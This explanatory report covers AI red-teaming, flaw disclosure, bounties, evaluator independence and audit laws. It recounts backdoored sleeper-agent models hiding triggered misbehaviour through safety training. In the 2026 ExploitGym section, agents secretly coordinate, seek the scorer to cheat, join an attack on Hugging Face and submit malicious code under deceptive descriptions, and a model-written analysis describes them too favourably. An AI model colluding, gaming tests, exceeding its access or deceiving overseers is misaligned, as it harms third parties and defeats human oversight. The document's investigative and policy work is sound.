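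Public contests continue, but often with a narrower goal. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited people to get answers to eight questions that a new set of filters was meant to block. Four of the 339 participants succeeded on all eight, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The US government's AI testing center, part of NIST, has also studied a contest run with the company Gray Swan. NIST found such contests especially useful for testing models that already resist known attacks, because people invent new ones.

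### A crash and a bad answer

Suppose a researcher finds two problems. A photo viewer crashes when it opens a certain damaged file, because of a buffer overflow like the one in Cisco's routers, and a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice to people who ask about a common medicine. She reports both, and each company has to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is, fix it and publish it.

The photo company's engineer opens the file in the same version of the program and sees the crash. One file is usually enough, though some memory errors depend on timing and take longer to repeat. The chatbot's failure is harder to repeat because it picks its words partly at random. If it gives the dangerous advice 2 percent of the time, an engineer who asks 50 times has a 36 percent chance of never seeing it (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). She would need about 150 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing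 it at least once. The researcher could also mislead her by sending only the failures. The 2024 event prevented this by recording every prompt and answer.

Software companies usually rate a flaw on a shared scale from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can use it and what the attacker gains. They argue about the scores but use the same criteria. There is no equally settled scale for a chatbot's answers. McGregor and colleagues found that the same answer could be harmful or harmless depending on why the person had asked, and that something illegal in one country might be normal in another. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as in two cases they cite of lawyers who filed court papers containing precedents that a chatbot had invented. It was hard to tell whether the chatbots had a particular flaw or were wrong about as often as people should have expected.

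To fix the viewer, a programmer adds a check on the file's size and opens the damaged file again. The chatbot's developer can retrain the model, but then has to estimate how often it still gives the dangerous advice. If engineers ask 3,000 times and never see it, they can be 95 percent confident only that it appears in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 answers. A chatbot that gets a million such questions might still give the advice up to about 1,000 times. The estimate also applies only to the wordings the engineers tried.

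Retraining can also hide a behavior without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to misbehave when a certain cue appeared, and the misbehavior survived standard safety training. Training on examples meant to provoke it taught some models to recognize the cue more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real cue appeared. The researchers had planted this behavior, and a natural flaw may be easier to remove. Still, a model passing a test after retraining is weaker evidence of a fix than a photo viewer no longer crashing.

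When the photo company publishes the flaw, it can list the affected versions and tell users to install the new one. Makers of other programs that use the same code can check them for the flaw. The chatbot's flaw may also exist in competitors' models that share no code with the chatbot, because developers train on similar text in similar ways. In the contest NIST analyzed, attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, though not the other way around. A researcher who tells only one developer may leave the most vulnerable models exposed, but publishing the details could give attackers an attack that works on several products.

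Disclosure deadlines rest on the assumption that the vendor can produce a fix and users can install it. For a model, the best available response may be a filter, closer monitoring or a warning against a particular use, as with OLMo and legal advice. A warning only helps users who heed it. McGregor and colleagues suggested that developers could list the uses they have evidence for and treat everything else as unsupported. Safety engineers already work in a similar way, but the rule would be harder to follow for companies that sell a chatbot as able to help with almost anything.

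### Safe harbor for AI researchers

A researcher who tests a chatbot uses the company's computers, and the company can close her account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that some researchers avoided safety tests, or didn't publish the results, because they feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Companies had research programs, but they chose which researchers could join.

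Under the proposal, companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed disclosure rules, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher looking for dangerous answers can type exactly what a criminal would. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted organizations could vouch for researchers, and that researchers could appeal suspensions. Vouching would help academics more than people who work alone under a handle.

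More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. After seeing a draft, OpenAI had already widened its legal promise to cover some model safety research, though it was unclear how far the protection went. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. It found that the researchers' trouble came mostly from companies' control over researchers' accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

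In 2025 Longpre and a larger group, which included software security experts, followed with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules for researchers to follow. Developers would run reporting programs with a wide scope and legal protection, and a shared center would pass reports to every company whose model might have the same flaw. The center would help the researcher in the example above, who doesn't know which other chatbots give the dangerous advice. It would also hold a collection of working attacks, which it would need to protect well.

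In January 2026, HackerOne published a safe harbor template for AI research that its customers can adopt. The large developers have mostly opened narrower programs.

| Bounty | What it paid for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many forbidden questions about weapons | Participants needed an invitation |
| OpenAI (2025) | $25,000 for the first jailbreak that worked on all ten of its biology and chemistry questions | OpenAI vetted applicants, who signed a nondisclosure agreement |
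| Google (2025) | Up to $20,000 before bonuses for security flaws in AI products, such as an assistant taking actions its user didn't want | Jailbreaks and harmful text didn't count |

In March 2026 OpenAI added a broader safety bounty, mainly for ways of misusing its agents, but excluded ordinary jailbreaks. None of these programs was designed for the report about medical advice, which involves no attack and no weapon. Companies have good reasons to pay first for reports of the worst dangers and to keep methods of getting weapons advice secret, but a nondisclosure agreement lets the company decide what the public learns about its product.

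### Who pays the testers

METR is funded by donations. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to its fundraising page, it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR discloses that the companies do give it access to models and let it use them for free.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people they work for, started in 2023 on grants from donors and later began selling tools for monitoring AI agents. The sales make it less dependent on donors, but the companies it tests could also become its customers. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need to please donors or customers.

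The British institute, METR and Apollo all depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which none of them has the legal power to demand. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can choose a different evaluator next time, or none. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, access and openness that several people in the field, including METR staff, worked on that year. Such a standard lets readers see when a company has offered an evaluator poor terms, but it doesn't prevent the company from offering them.

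Outside auditors sometimes get fairly good terms. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of the risk that a company's own agents would cause harm on purpose. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* adds that the companies could decide which private evidence METR published but had no control over the rest of the text.

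### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to attack programs through known flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages through a system for installing software. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about the program that scored the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were searching for ways to cheat.

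METR sent two people, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They worked at OpenAI for six days under terms agreed on July 29:

- They would answer seven questions, covering such matters as which models took part, what the agents did and whether they hid it. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior.
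- OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13. The agents' misuse of message boards had begun in May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.
- How training had produced the behavior was outside the investigation, as were OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another attack.
- METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could remove any other private information from the public report.
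- OpenAI paid no fee but let METR use its models for free. METR estimated that this use was worth about $400,000.

The day before the agreement, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation would need, and it got some of those things at OpenAI. The Decoder summarized the list in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| What METR said investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
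|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, but not the research model behind the other 95 percent |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, with most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since training was outside the agreed questions |

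OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the main model after the attack. The restriction may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant METR couldn't rerun the model to see what would have changed its behavior.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit by METR and gave the team about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. When METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it a much larger set.

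That set was too large for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although other copies of the same model had joined the attack. The analysis sometimes missed data or described the agents too favorably. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie.

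OpenAI published its own account the same day, August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR hadn't seen that account beforehand and didn't check its claims.

Readers of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, were glad the report existed but unhappy with the terms. One thought the team was far too small and the questions far too narrow. Another said no other industry would call a report independent if the company being investigated could redact it. They wanted investigators with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes without needing an airline's consent.

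METR wrote that its report disclosed every removal by OpenAI that was important to the conclusions. The findings were also embarrassing enough to suggest that OpenAI hadn't turned the report into publicity. But METR's staff admitted that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in the future, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The limits on scope probably mattered more than the redactions, because readers can see where OpenAI removed a number, but outsiders don't know what METR would have found in the weeks it didn't examine.

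### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch the company make decisions, rather than come in after an accident to answer a list of questions.

By early November there had been some progress, mostly from METR. On October 22 it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and had found new vulnerabilities in it. It isn't clear whether OpenAI counts this toward its pledge. The work was temporary, and METR had done similar work at Anthropic months before anyone made the pledges. METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5.

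These reviews are public, which makes it easier to judge whether the evaluator was willing to criticize. The pledges are voluntary, and they would be worth more if the companies also agreed on who chooses the evaluators, what the evaluators may publish and whether a company can dismiss them.

Evaluators with this much access also become targets. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive, but a group that works inside several competing laboratories may one day hold secrets from all of them.

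### Audits required by law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The law, SB 315, requires audits of companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

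The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, including the safety plan the law requires it to publish, and examines the internal controls meant to keep it in compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the standard as substantial compliance. A company could pass by faithfully following a weak safety plan, so a good audit report wouldn't mean that a model was safe.

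The access rules are stronger than METR's terms at OpenAI. According to Wilson Sonsini, a developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. The public will get a summary. Before the governor signed the bill, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explained that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result.

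Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in AI safety and to do work that meets generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but it doesn't license them. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, while people who test frontier models are still working theirs out. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, but the code doesn't settle what counts as adequate.

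Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's AGI readiness team, launched AVERI, a nonprofit preparing for this work, in January 2026. Sean McGregor, lead author of the report on the 2024 DEF CON event, is a co-founder, according to the podcast Practical AI. AVERI's first framework set out four levels of assurance, based on the idea that a credible audit needs deep access to private information. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reported that AVERI has since tried the approach in a pilot audit of Google DeepMind. By supporting the Illinois bill, AVERI has helped create demand for the kind of work it does, but it doesn't take cash from the companies it audits.

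California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, covers AI auditors rather than AI companies. Its 2025 text would require auditors to enroll with a state agency from 2027. The agency would publish a list of them and take reports of misconduct, making it easier to find out who does this work and who has complaints against them. Enrollment wouldn't test auditors' competence, and it would be much less demanding than Singapore's license for penetration testers.

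Illinois's rule on fees prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Companies that pay for penetration tests can already look for an easy one. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

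The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most, and smoke is easier to measure than the safety of a model. But a state could copy most of the design by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself, instead of having developers hire them, as SB 315 does.
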